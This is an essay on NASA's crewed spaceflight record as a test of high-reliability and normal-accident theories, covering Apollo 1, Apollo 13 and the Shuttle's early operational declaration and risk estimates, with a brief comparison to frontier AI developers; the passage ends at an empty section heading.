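# NASA human spaceflight as a test of high reliability at the technological frontier

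## Two theories of accidents, and why NASA is a hard case

High-reliability theory is a body of research on organizations that run dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents. Its proponents hold that sound design and management can produce such a record even though people make mistakes. They drew this conclusion from organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, where the work is hazardous but familiar. NASA's human spaceflight programme is one of the best-documented tests of whether an organization can also be highly reliable with technology it does not yet fully understand.

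NASA has flown people since 1961, and most crews have come home. Three astronauts died in January 1967 when fire broke out in an Apollo capsule during a ground test. Seven died when the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in 1986, and seven more when Columbia broke apart on its return in 2003. Before both Shuttle accidents, managers knew that the part that later failed had been malfunctioning for years.

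People concerned with frontier AI developers, the companies that train and deploy the most capable general-purpose AI models, look to NASA's record because those companies also release systems whose behaviour their own engineers cannot fully predict. The companies work under commercial pressure and their product changes every few months, so their situation is closer to NASA's than to an aircraft carrier's.

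### The Berkeley studies

Research on high reliability began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, with Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They studied organizations that seemed prone to fail but had not, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, whereas most accident researchers work backwards from an accident. The group gained access to the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They also studied the utility's grid managers.

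The carriers supplied the most vivid evidence. A jet lands on a carrier by catching a steel cable, and for every landing the crew must set four arresting engines to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. A setting that is too heavy can tear out the tailhook, and one that is too light can let the plane roll off the deck into the sea. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reported that the USS Enterprise had just taken its 250,000th landing, or about a million settings, without one recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. As many as a dozen people listened on the circuit while operators called out and repeated the numbers. Even the most junior sailor on deck had a duty to halt flights on seeing a danger, without asking anyone, and was not punished for being wrong. Almost the entire crew changed every forty months, so the crew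 trained continuously.

Several conditions made this possible, the most obvious being repetition. In heavy operations a carrier crew made between 600 and 1,000 settings a day, so even rare kinds of mistakes had many chances to be noticed. The technology was also well understood. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote of decisions made with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) quote this line against them in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, because it seems to exclude most of the systems one would worry about. No single person on a carrier knew every task, as Rochlin and colleagues stressed, but someone aboard knew each one.

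Steady funding also mattered, though the Navy had no guarantee of it. The Berkeley team followed one carrier whose pre-deployment training the Navy had cut by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding ocean exercise, and the risks to people and equipment visibly rose.

The last condition concerns trial and error. Rochlin's criteria for a high-reliability organization, which Roberts reprints, include a reluctance to learn the main task by making mistakes, for fear that the first error will be the last trial. An organization can avoid learning that way only if somebody has already learned the task. Carrier crews had learned to handle jets by doing it at sea over decades. In 1987 the Soviet Union was fitting out a large carrier of its own, and Rochlin and colleagues predicted that, barring remarkable luck, its navy would lose lives while it learned. The founders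 of high-reliability theory thus expected a newcomer to a hard technology to have accidents. Their theory described a mature state, which Roberts says each of the organizations they studied took many years to reach.

### Five principles

Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist who joined the Berkeley group early, and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed the findings into five principles. Their book *Managing the Unexpected* illustrates them with a failure, the Cerro Grande fire of May 2000. A crew in New Mexico set out to burn 300 acres of dry vegetation but lost control of the fire, which destroyed 235 homes and caused a billion dollars in damage.

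1. Preoccupation with failure: people treat a small lapse as a symptom of something larger. Four other planned burns nearby had escaped in the two weeks before, and the crew lit this one anyway.
2. Reluctance to simplify: people distrust tidy categories. The crew's leader had rated the burn's difficulty on a scale that someone had posted online by mistake, and the resulting score was too low.
3. Sensitivity to operations: managers attend to what the front line is facing at that moment. As the flames spread, officials argued over who would pay for more firefighters.
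4. Commitment to resilience: the organization keeps enough in reserve to recover from errors. By the time relief came, the remaining crew had worked for close to thirty hours.
5. Deference to expertise: decisions go to whoever knows most, whatever their rank. At three in the morning the leader on the mountain asked for twenty fresh firefighters, and a temporary dispatcher replied that the request must wait for a supervisor who came in at seven.

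Breaches of such principles are easy to find after a disaster, but it is harder to say beforehand how much preoccupation with failure is enough. The principles also depend on routine, which the carriers had in abundance. Experienced carrier crews do not follow every word on the radio; they listen for departures from the routine. With a vehicle that has flown ten times, engineers may have no settled idea of what normal looks like, so an odd reading could be a warning or simply how the vehicle behaves.

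### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow had reached a much gloomier view in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His normal accident theory focuses on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that the system has little slack, so one event quickly forces the next and nobody has time to stop or substitute something else. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since another lecturer can cover for an absent one. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one, however hard people try to prevent it.

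His chief example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left their valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should, but then stuck open. A newly installed indicator showed only that the command to close had been sent, so the operators believed the valve had shut while cooling water was pouring out of the reactor. Steam pockets then made the water level look too high, and the operators followed their training and cut back the emergency water supply. More than half the core melted. According to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, three of the four failures had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone.

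On this view, better management can only partly solve the problem, because tight coupling and complexity require opposite kinds of control. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because responses must be fast and only people at the top see the whole system, while complex systems need local discretion, because only people close to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of faults. Perrow concluded that society should abandon or drastically redesign the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic. They object that Perrow considered little besides adding backups, which do add complexity, but engineers can also eliminate hazards or simplify designs.

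Perrow's chart of industries puts space missions near nuclear plants, among the complex and tightly coupled systems that his theory says are prone to normal accidents. But *Accidents, Normal* classes Challenger as an avoidable accident in which designers, managers and workers made large mistakes. A NASA disaster therefore supports normal accident theory only if the organization did nothing seriously wrong and the system failed anyway.

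### Sagan's comparison

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified records of American nuclear weapons. He stated the optimists' case fairly. *High reliability organizations* (2019) sets out his list of what reliable organizations share, which includes leaders who put safety first, independent backups, authority for those closest to the danger, and learning from near misses. The nuclear forces looked like a good candidate for high reliability because they had ample money, military discipline and no accidental detonation in their history. Robertson's review of the book lists the main episodes Sagan examined, including the Cuban missile crisis and the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule in Greenland.

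During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm sounded the signal for pilots to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear missiles. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Sagan judged that normal accident theory explained such events better. He also extended the theory, arguing that training and learning had suffered because groups inside the nuclear forces protected their own interests, and that safety devices, like the alarm at Volk Field, had themselves created dangers. He is persuasive about how much luck was involved, but his verdict is less decisive than it looks. The outcome also fits high-reliability theory, since the officer reached the runway in time.

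The original Berkeley cases do not settle the matter either. Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart, which would make its record consistent with Perrow's theory. Selection is also a problem, since Roberts concedes that most researchers in the field pick organizations already thought to be reliable and then look for what they do. According to *Accidents, Normal*, accident investigators make the opposite mistake by blaming whatever conditions they find at the wrecked plant without ever visiting plants that had the same conditions and no accident. NASA is valuable here because a single agency has had both successes and disasters, with detailed records of each.

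### NASA against the conditions

NASA had almost none of the carriers' advantages, and it has never had much repetition. The Mercury capsule carried six crews, Gemini ten and the Apollo spacecraft fifteen; the Shuttle flew 135 times in thirty years. So few flights reveal very little about rare failures. A carrier crew that set its arresting engines wrongly once in a hundred times would have found out the same day. But a spacecraft that is lost on average once in a hundred flights has about a 79 per cent chance (0.99^24) of completing its first 24 flights safely. Challenger was lost on the Shuttle's 25th flight, and the 24 successes before it were consistent with a risk that no airline would tolerate.

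NASA never fully understood the hardware either. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, count 4,222 components whose failure could have led to the loss of a Shuttle, some of them with backups. When Columbia was lost, 3,222 critical items were flying under waivers, which are formal permissions to fly without meeting a stated requirement. Like the Navy, NASA could not tolerate fatal errors, but it could learn some of what it needed to know only by flying.

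NASA also faced political pressure over deadlines and budgets. President Kennedy set the date for the Moon landing. In the decade before Columbia's loss, the Shuttle budget fell by 40 per cent in purchasing power, according to Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, and NASA promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 2004. Managers issued screensavers that counted down to that date. A carrier captain in peacetime can call off flying in bad weather with little consequence, but a late Shuttle delayed the station flights scheduled after it.

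Dulac and colleagues conclude that the Shuttle was at the opposite extreme from the cases on which high-reliability theory is based, though the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) still found both theories useful as yardsticks. If NASA could not have met the theory's conditions, its accidents provide little evidence against the theory where those conditions hold, but a good deal of evidence about whether the theory's advice can help organizations that work without them.

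### The Shuttle and the decision to launch

The Shuttle had three main parts. The orbiter was the winged vehicle that carried the crew and cargo and glided back to a runway; Challenger and Columbia were orbiters. The external tank, a large cylinder covered in insulating foam, held the liquid hydrogen and oxygen for the orbiter's three main engines, and NASA discarded it on every flight. Two solid rocket boosters, attached to the sides of the tank, supplied most of the thrust for the first two minutes. Workers assembled each booster from segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints. Those first two minutes were very tightly coupled, because nobody could shut a booster down once it was alight and, for most of the programme, the crew could not escape while the boosters burned.

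The authority to launch ran through several layers. In the 1980s contractors first certified their own hardware to a NASA project office. The offices for the boosters, tank and main engines were at Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, and the office for the orbiter was at Johnson Space Center in Texas. Project managers answered to the Shuttle programme manager, also at Johnson, who answered to the associate administrator for space flight in Washington. Each layer held its own review, ending a week or two before launch with the flight readiness review, the formal meeting at which managers certify that the vehicle and mission are ready. Two days before liftoff a mission management team took over and dealt with any new problem until the crew landed. The launch director at Kennedy Space Center in Florida ran the countdown and gave the final go-ahead. An engineer worried about one seal or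 one patch of foam therefore had to persuade several layers of managers in turn, each with more of the vehicle to consider and less time for each part.

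## From Apollo to the Shuttle, 1961–1981: how NASA's engineering culture changed

NASA grew out of government laboratories, and its engineers kept their laboratory habits long after the agency had become much larger. In the 1960s and 1970s, just over 80 per cent of its technical core had worked with the older bodies that the government merged into NASA, according to Kraemer's *Organizing for Exploration*. At the largest of these, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, civil servants did most of the research themselves and fellow specialists judged it. The Army's rocket group in Alabama, which included German engineers, liked to develop hardware in its own shops. Both organizations valued technical judgment above political skill.

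These habits were useful in Apollo because an engineer who had built and tested valves could tell when a contractor's report about a valve was wrong. Argument was also fairly open. ASK Magazine's *ASK Bookshelf*, a NASA review of Howard McCurdy's history *Inside NASA*, describes engineers who looked for ways their designs could fail and midlevel managers who could dissent "without restraint". The burden of proof was on those who wanted to fly, who had to show that the vehicle was safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan adds in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997) that this proof had to be quantitative, so hunches, though welcome in the laboratory, did not count in a decision to launch.

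### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in Florida. They lay in the command module, the cone-shaped capsule that carried Apollo crews, on top of an unfueled rocket. Shortly after 6:30 p.m. they reported a fire. Less than twenty seconds later the capsule burst, as Brown recounts in *Accidents, Engineering, and History at NASA* (2006). All three men died of asphyxia from the toxic gases.

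The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* named an electrical arc as the most probable ignition source, though nobody ever confirmed it. It placed the arc near the floor, where power wiring ran past the equipment that controlled the cabin's air. The fire spread through nylon netting and Velcro strips, which workers would have removed before a real flight. Pipes then melted and spilled a coolant that also burned.

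The fire spread so fast because the capsule held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch. Ordinary air has a pressure of 14.7, of which oxygen contributes about 3, so the cabin had more than five times the usual oxygen pressure. The pressure also trapped the crew, because the inner hatch opened inwards and the gas held it shut. Rescuers took about five minutes to open all the hatches, and the first doctors arrived after about twelve minutes or more, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968).

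No fire or medical crews were standing by, because neither NASA nor the contractor had classed the test as hazardous. The only explanation the senators heard was that a fire needs fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition, and that NASA officials believed they had eliminated every such source. The reasoning was sound, but it meant that three lives depended entirely on preventing ignition, in a capsule whose wiring the board found badly designed and badly installed. The Senate committee blamed "overconfidence and complacency" after years of testing spacecraft in pure oxygen without such an accident.

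Many of the board's other findings are hard to reconcile with Apollo's reputation for rigour. The contractor, North American Aviation, had delivered the capsule with 113 significant engineering orders not carried out. Nobody had run a vibration test on a complete spacecraft. NASA issued 209 pages of changes to the test procedure the evening before the fire, and the test went ahead on an oral agreement although nobody had signed the list of conditions for starting it. Samuel Phillips, who ran the Apollo programme, had written to North American in 1965, more than a year before the fire, that he could find no "substantive basis for confidence in future performance".

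NASA did not fly another crew until October 1968. Before then, engineers fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced flammable materials, and filled the cabin on the launch pad with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. The review board had reproduced the accident closely by burning a full-scale mock-up, and it told NASA to test the new design in the same way. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, links working engineers' freedom to challenge a design at any time to the period after the fire. If he is right, part of the Apollo culture that people later admired was a response to the deaths of three astronauts in that fire.

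Congress was less impressed by NASA's response. Donald Rumsfeld, then a congressman from Illinois, complained that the agency was in effect investigating itself, and asked why it had no independent safety organization. Congress responded by creating the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in NASA's authorization act for 1968. The panel reviews safety and reports to NASA and Congress, but it can only advise. Carroll Dunn, an Army engineer, recalled in the oral history *Carroll H. Dunn* that NASA's administrator, James Webb, struggled to find members who had experience of major projects but no existing ties to the agency. The panel still exists, and NASA announced a public meeting of it for August 2026.

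### Apollo 13

Three years after the fire, in April 1970, an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on its way to the Moon. The tank's heater had thermostat switches to prevent overheating. During a ground procedure, workers ran the heater at a higher voltage than the switches could take, and the switches fused shut. The tank then grew hot enough to damage the insulation on the wiring inside, and nobody noticed. In flight, the bare wires short-circuited and started a fire in the oxygen.

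The crew moved into the lunar module, the small craft meant for landing on the Moon, and lived in it for most of the journey back while engineers on the ground improvised ways to stretch its power, water and air. In the terms of high-reliability theory, NASA responded with great resilience, but its earlier preoccupation with failure had not extended to a pair of switches.

### Budgets, contractors and centres

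NASA's budget began shrinking before the first Moon landing, falling from $24.7 billion in 1965 to $10.1 billion in 1975 in 2002 dollars, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Starting from these cuts, McCurdy argued in *The decay of NASA's technical culture* (1989) that the agency's first decade had produced a culture capable of very high reliability, and that pressures since 1970 had worn it down. As staff ceilings came down, NASA let craft and technical support workers go and bought the same services from companies. The engineers who stayed handled less hardware and administered more contracts. McCurdy thought contracting had changed the technical culture more than any other single factor. He also found that practices had changed a great deal but underlying assumptions hardly at all, so NASA's people could keep believing in hands-on engineering while doing less and less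 of it.

According to Kraemer's figures, NASA has always spent between about 80 and 90 per cent of its budget outside the agency, and it relied most heavily on contractors' staff at the height of Apollo. It had between three and four contractor employees for each of its own in 1960 and eleven in 1965, after which the ratio fell. Between 1960 and 1965 the number of procurement actions rose from about 44,000 to almost 300,000 while the agency's own staff only tripled, so engineers were already turning into overworked contract monitors. More than four-fifths of the engineers NASA recruited in its first decade ended up in management. In the early 1960s a government review warned President Kennedy that federal laboratories were losing their competence to contractors.

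The erosion that McCurdy described therefore began during Apollo, and rapid growth probably did as much to start it as the later cuts. Petrovic (1982) wrote a dissertation on the "eclipse of NASA" four years before the Challenger accident, so the diagnosis at least does not rest on hindsight.

Rivalry between NASA's field centres also grew as money became scarce. The centres managed the contractors and housed the technical experts, which gave them so much independence that people called them fiefdoms. The review board had already listed poor relations between centres among the problems behind the fire.

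### The Shuttle compromise

President Nixon approved the Shuttle in January 1972, after NASA had promised that it would largely pay for itself. It would launch commercial, military and scientific satellites, and fly so often that each launch would be cheap. NASA had not needed to make such promises for Apollo. Jones says that NASA greatly exaggerated both the number of flights and the savings, because the Shuttle programme was unpopular and often close to cancellation.

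To win the Air Force's support, NASA accepted a large cargo bay for the orbiter and wings that would let it glide far to either side of its path. The White House budget office held down development costs, so NASA gave up its plan for a fully reusable craft and settled for a disposable external tank and for solid rocket boosters, which were cheaper to develop than liquid-fuelled ones.

Apollo crews sat above their rocket, with a small escape rocket to pull the capsule clear, and came home behind a sturdy heat shield. Shuttle crews sat beside the tank and boosters, relied on fragile tiles for protection during re-entry, and had no escape rocket. Even better management could not later remove those hazards without a new design. The promise to Congress also made it hard to stop and investigate problems, because the programme had to justify its cost by flying.

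### Vaughan's three cultures

Vaughan argues that Apollo's original technical culture, which demanded rigorous quantitative analysis, survived into the Shuttle years but had to compete with two newer sets of demands. The first, which she calls political accountability, arose because funding now depended on keeping to the schedule, and everybody who worked on the hardware knew it without being told. The second, bureaucratic accountability, came from the paperwork needed to coordinate so many contractors and parts, and the Reagan administration later added more. Engineers spent evenings and weekends on forms, and came to feel that if they had followed every procedure, they had done all they could for safety.

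The three could combine badly. Suppose an engineer has a vague worry about a part that is behaving oddly. Under the technical culture, no one acts on the worry without numbers, and getting them would require more tests, which would delay the schedule. Existing data seem to show that the part is good enough, and the engineer has completed every required review, so the flight goes ahead. On this account, Apollo's insistence on data helped to silence doubts once engineers no longer had time to collect it. The problem grew worse when NASA declared the Shuttle operational after its fourth flight.

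Vaughan explains in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that she built this account from interviews and an archive of more than 122,000 pages. When she sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, only Roger Boisjoly, a contractor's engineer who had opposed the Challenger launch, objected to her interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had a point, since an account in which everyone conforms leaves little room for the people who did not. Another weakness is that her archive concerns the Shuttle's boosters, so it cannot show how Apollo engineers treated similar doubts. The unsigned checklist of January 1967 is a reason to be sceptical of her reference in *Changing NASA* (2006) to Apollo's "original, pure technical culture".

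### How much was culture?

Apollo's flight record is weaker evidence for its engineering culture than it looks. All fifteen crews that flew came home, but fifteen flights prove as little about safety as the Shuttle's first 24 did. A vehicle with a one in 25 chance of killing its crew on each flight would complete fifteen flights safely about 54 per cent of the time (0.96^15). Over its whole career, the Shuttle lost crews on fewer than one in 25 flights. The flights alone don't show which vehicle was safer, and Apollo also lost a crew on the ground.

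Luck contributed to Apollo's success. Apollo 13's tank exploded on the outward journey, while the crew still had an unused lunar module to shelter in. Apollo 8 had flown around the Moon in December 1968 without one, and the same explosion on that flight would have killed its crew. Apollo 8 was also a bold choice because it was only the third flight of the Saturn V. On the second, which carried no crew, the rocket had shaken violently and two engines had shut down early.

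NASA's managers knew less about these odds than they could have. Jones reports that an early analysis put Apollo's chance of success below 5 per cent, and that the administrator stopped the work, fearing "irreparable harm" from such numbers. Apollo then landed on the Moon in six attempts out of seven. The estimate had plainly been far too pessimistic, but NASA's safety chief took the broader view that statistics counted for nothing and that careful design reduced risk. Jones regards this attitude as the fundamental cause of the Shuttle's dangers, because its designers never had to confront a realistic estimate of the risk. That is probably an overstatement, since money really was limited in 1972 and NASA might have dismissed a frightening estimate as it had the earlier one.

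Money explains much of the change, but not all of it. The fire happened when NASA's budget was still close to its peak, so ample funding alone did not make the agency careful. But it did let NASA ground its crews for more than twenty months after the fire, rebuild the capsule and still meet Kennedy's deadline. NASA could also afford to launch the Saturn V twice without a crew before putting astronauts aboard. The Shuttle, by contrast, carried two astronauts on its first launch, in April 1981.

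## Calling the Shuttle operational, 1982–1985

Columbia flew three more times in the fifteen months after its first launch, always with a crew of two. The fourth flight ended on 4 July 1982 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, where President Reagan spoke to an Independence Day crowd. "The test flights are over," he said (Reagan Library 1982). He said that from the next flight, Columbia and its sister ships would be "fully operational" and provide economical and routine access to space.

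Owners treat an operational vehicle as understood and fit for routine use, whereas engineers fly a developmental one partly to learn how it behaves. Ken Mattingly, who commanded the Shuttle's fourth flight, did not think it was operational yet. He told a colleague that reaching that point would take a hundred flights, according to AmericaSpace's *Doing Tab November* (2022). On the third flight, Columbia had lost 36 protective tiles and pieces of 14 others.

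### Why NASA wanted the label

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives two reasons for the early declaration. NASA wanted approval for a space station, which would not move forward while the Shuttle still counted as developmental. James Beggs, NASA's administrator, argued in 1983 that work on a station could start at any time because "the Shuttle is now operational". The other reason was that Ariane, a European rocket, was competing to launch commercial satellites by 1982. NASA offered customers a launch for $42 million, less than a third of its cost, and advertised the Shuttle in a brochure called *We Deliver*.

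Both reasons stemmed from the cost estimates NASA had used to justify the programme. In 1972 it had told the White House that a flight would cost $7.7 million. Much of the cost of a launch system goes on staff and facilities, which NASA had to pay for however rarely the Shuttle flew, so the economic case depended on spreading that cost over 50 flights a year.

By 1985 NASA had lowered its target to 24 flights a year, to be reached by 1990. It flew nine in 1985, the most it ever flew in a year. Each flight cost more than $140 million, nearly seven times the promised figure after adjusting for inflation. Planners had expected to prepare a returned orbiter for its next launch in ten working days, but by the end of 1985 the average was 67 days. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that even nine flights had strained the system and that NASA would probably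 have failed to fly the 15 it had scheduled for 1986.

### What changed after the fourth flight

The most direct change was that NASA stopped using ejection seats. Columbia had them for its two test pilots, on the theory that the test flights would resolve all the unknowns. The seats gave good protection during the descent, from about 100,000 feet down to landing. They were much less useful during the climb, because a pilot who ejected would have passed through the exhaust of the boosters and engines. NASA gave them up because operational flights needed larger crews and the flight deck had room for only two of the seats.

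NASA considered other ways to save a crew and rejected them all. An estimate made before the orbiter was built found that a separable crew cabin would add 14,000 pounds and cost $292 million in 1971 dollars. Eight days after Reagan's speech, a senior official at headquarters asked for another look at ways to cut off the boosters' thrust in flight. Gerald Griffin, director of Johnson Space Center, replied that the failures requiring such a system were either very unlikely or structural risks that NASA would normally accept. He also advised against more work on bailing out or ditching in the sea. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it highly unlikely that any of these systems would have saved Challenger's crew. They might have helped in other emergencies, such as when an orbiter could not glide far enough to reach a runway.

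The first four crews also wore full pressure suits, which would have kept them alive if the cabin lost its air or they had to eject at high altitude. From the fifth flight until the Challenger accident, crews launched in cloth coveralls and helmets.

NASA also gave up much of its ability to measure what the vehicle was doing. For its first five flights, Columbia carried a package that could record readings from 4,000 sensors, including strain gauges and thermometers. The package weighed about 11,000 pounds and filled a good part of the cargo bay, so NASA removed it to make room for the Spacelab laboratory. The planned replacement could record 855 sensors. In January 1983 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report to the NASA Administrator* (1983) warned that schedule pressure seemed to have made NASA less rigorous in certifying changes. For a lighter external tank, for example,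 NASA had reduced the required margin between the greatest expected load and the load at which the tank might fail from 40 to 25 per cent for some loads, and had decided not to test the tank to the higher load.

Declaring the Shuttle operational committed NASA to a flight rate that made an existing shortage of spare parts serious. An operational fleet needs a large stock of spares, but NASA had been postponing their purchase since the mid-1970s. By 1983 the safety panel was already objecting to workers taking parts from one orbiter to fit another. Each swap gave people another chance to damage both vehicles. In October 1985 NASA cut $83.3 million from the $285.3 million that the orbiter's managers said they needed for logistics. Before Challenger's last flight, workers took 45 of the about 300 parts it needed from other orbiters. One manager at Kennedy Space Center thought the shortage would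 have brought the programme "to our knees" by the spring of 1986.

Finally, NASA began inviting passengers. By early 1986 it had flown citizens of six other countries, specialists from private companies, Senator Jake Garn and Representative Bill Nelson. NASA added Nelson to a flight that already had seven crew members, two months before its scheduled launch. To make room, it moved Gregory Jarvis, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft, to Challenger's next flight, on which he and Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, died. Late additions of people and experiments also took up mission planners' time. Harold Draughon, who managed mission integration at Johnson, complained that he was "working on chicken eggs" instead of the rocket stages that satellites needed.

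The faster schedule also left engineers little time to learn from one flight before the next. NASA held the flight readiness review for Challenger's last mission while Columbia was still in orbit. Columbia then landed with badly damaged brakes, and workers found new O-ring erosion in the boosters recovered from its launch. The engineer in charge of the brakes received the inspection report one day before Challenger took off, and did not learn how bad the damage was until two days after the accident. Challenger was supposed to make the first Florida landing since an orbiter had burst a tyre there the previous April.

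### How much testing four flights provided

American regulators require a new airliner with a new type of turbine engine to fly at least 300 hours to show that it works reliably, and manufacturers usually fly several test aircraft for much longer. The X-15, an experimental rocket plane of the 1960s, remained a research aircraft through all 199 of its flights.

The Shuttle's four test flights added up to almost three weeks in orbit, but the most violent phases were short. The boosters burned for about two minutes per flight, which gave NASA roughly eight minutes of flight experience with them. The orbiter had returned from orbit four times. Unlike earlier American spacecraft, the Shuttle carried a crew on its first launch. NASA had tested the engines, boosters, tank and orbiter separately on the ground and relied on calculations to certify the assembled vehicle.

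The safety panel concluded that the test series had been too short to cover the full range of conditions NASA had designed the Shuttle for. It expected the shakedown to last another five years or more. The ninth flight, for example, would carry a heavier cargo and land at a greater weight than any before it. NASA would therefore still be testing the Shuttle, with customers' cargo on board and fewer instruments to record the results.

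### One in 100,000 or one in 100

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman reported NASA staff's estimates of how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Working engineers put the chance near 1 in 100, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose one.

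The record of earlier rockets gave the engineers' figure some support. The official responsible for public safety during launches had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature solid-fuel rocket, that great care might bring the risk slightly below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

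He made his own estimate for the main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, mostly early on. He allowed for one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. Since each engine runs for about 500 seconds per flight, that gave a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per flight, not counting faults that engineers already knew about. Marshall's engineers put the risk from the engines at 1 in 300, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. Some engineers were therefore optimistic too, and having a product to defend may have mattered as much as being a manager.

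Feynman also traced how NASA's engine standards slipped. NASA had originally planned to certify an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failing. Then cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest found after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. American aviation rules count a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA set 1,375 seconds as the limit for all such blades, even though nobody knew how long before that inspection the crack had formed. Some officials then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, a definition under which no engine had failed.

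Feynman found a much better attitude among the people who checked the Shuttle's flight software. An independent group tested every change as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests as unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history. Feynman thought NASA should resist, since even a small change to one program could affect others. The software group shows that careful habits could survive inside NASA under the same schedule, but also that a good record could become a reason to stop funding them.

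Feynman suggested that the managers might have given their figure to reassure the government and protect their funding, or might have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers. He did not choose between these explanations.

### What 24 successes could show

By January 1986 the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If every flight has the same independent probability *p* of disaster, the probability of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 24 flights, this is 79 per cent using the engineers' estimate of *p* and 99.98 per cent using the managers'. The safe record was only about 1.27 times as likely if the managers were right, so it gave almost no reason to prefer their estimate.

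Another approach is to ask how dangerous the Shuttle could have been without making its record very surprising. A common convention is to find the value of *p* at which a perfect record would occur only 5 per cent of the time. For 24 flights:

(1 − *p*)^24 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12

After 24 successes, the record was still compatible with a risk of up to about 12 per cent per flight, or 1 in 8.5, which is the 95 per cent upper bound. The same calculation gives 53 per cent after the four test flights. To bring the bound down to 1 in 100, NASA would have needed 298 safe flights in a row, more than twice as many as the Shuttle ever made. Demonstrating a risk of 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000 safe flights.

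The calculation counts each flight only as a success or a failure, but engineers could also inspect what came back. What they found was evidence against the managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 risk. Feynman argued that a vehicle that safe should have many uneventful flights in a row, but the Shuttle kept having damaged parts and near failures.

The accident on the 25th flight made the managers' figure almost impossible to defend. The chance of losing a Shuttle within 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000 if the managers were right, and 22 per cent if the engineers were.

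The engineers had probably been too optimistic as well. Near the end of the programme, NASA's safety office at Johnson estimated the risk again, using what it had learned in thirty years. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relayed the results from *Florida Today*. The estimated chance of losing a Shuttle was 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011. On those figures, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in the first 25 flights, and its chance of completing the first 24 safely was about 7 per cent. We cannot tell from the record whether NASA had been very lucky or the later analysts, who knew which parts had failed, somewhat overestimated the early risk.

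*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011), a Johnson Space Center paper based on the same kind of analysis, found that the Shuttle barely became safer over its first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with the main sources of risk. The risk fell in steps, with the largest drops after the two accidents. This is evidence against the idea that the Shuttle would become safe simply by flying often.

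Anyone at NASA could have done the calculation above in 1982 or 1985 and found that a risk of 1 in 10 was entirely possible. John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in 2011, said of the early risk that "there was no way to know at the time", but that was true only of the exact number.

The Shuttle program lost two orbiters in its 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' figure had been correct, the chance of two or more losses would have been roughly one in a million. The overall rate is close to what the engineers told Feynman, but it averages a dangerous early period with a safer later one.

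### The case for the label

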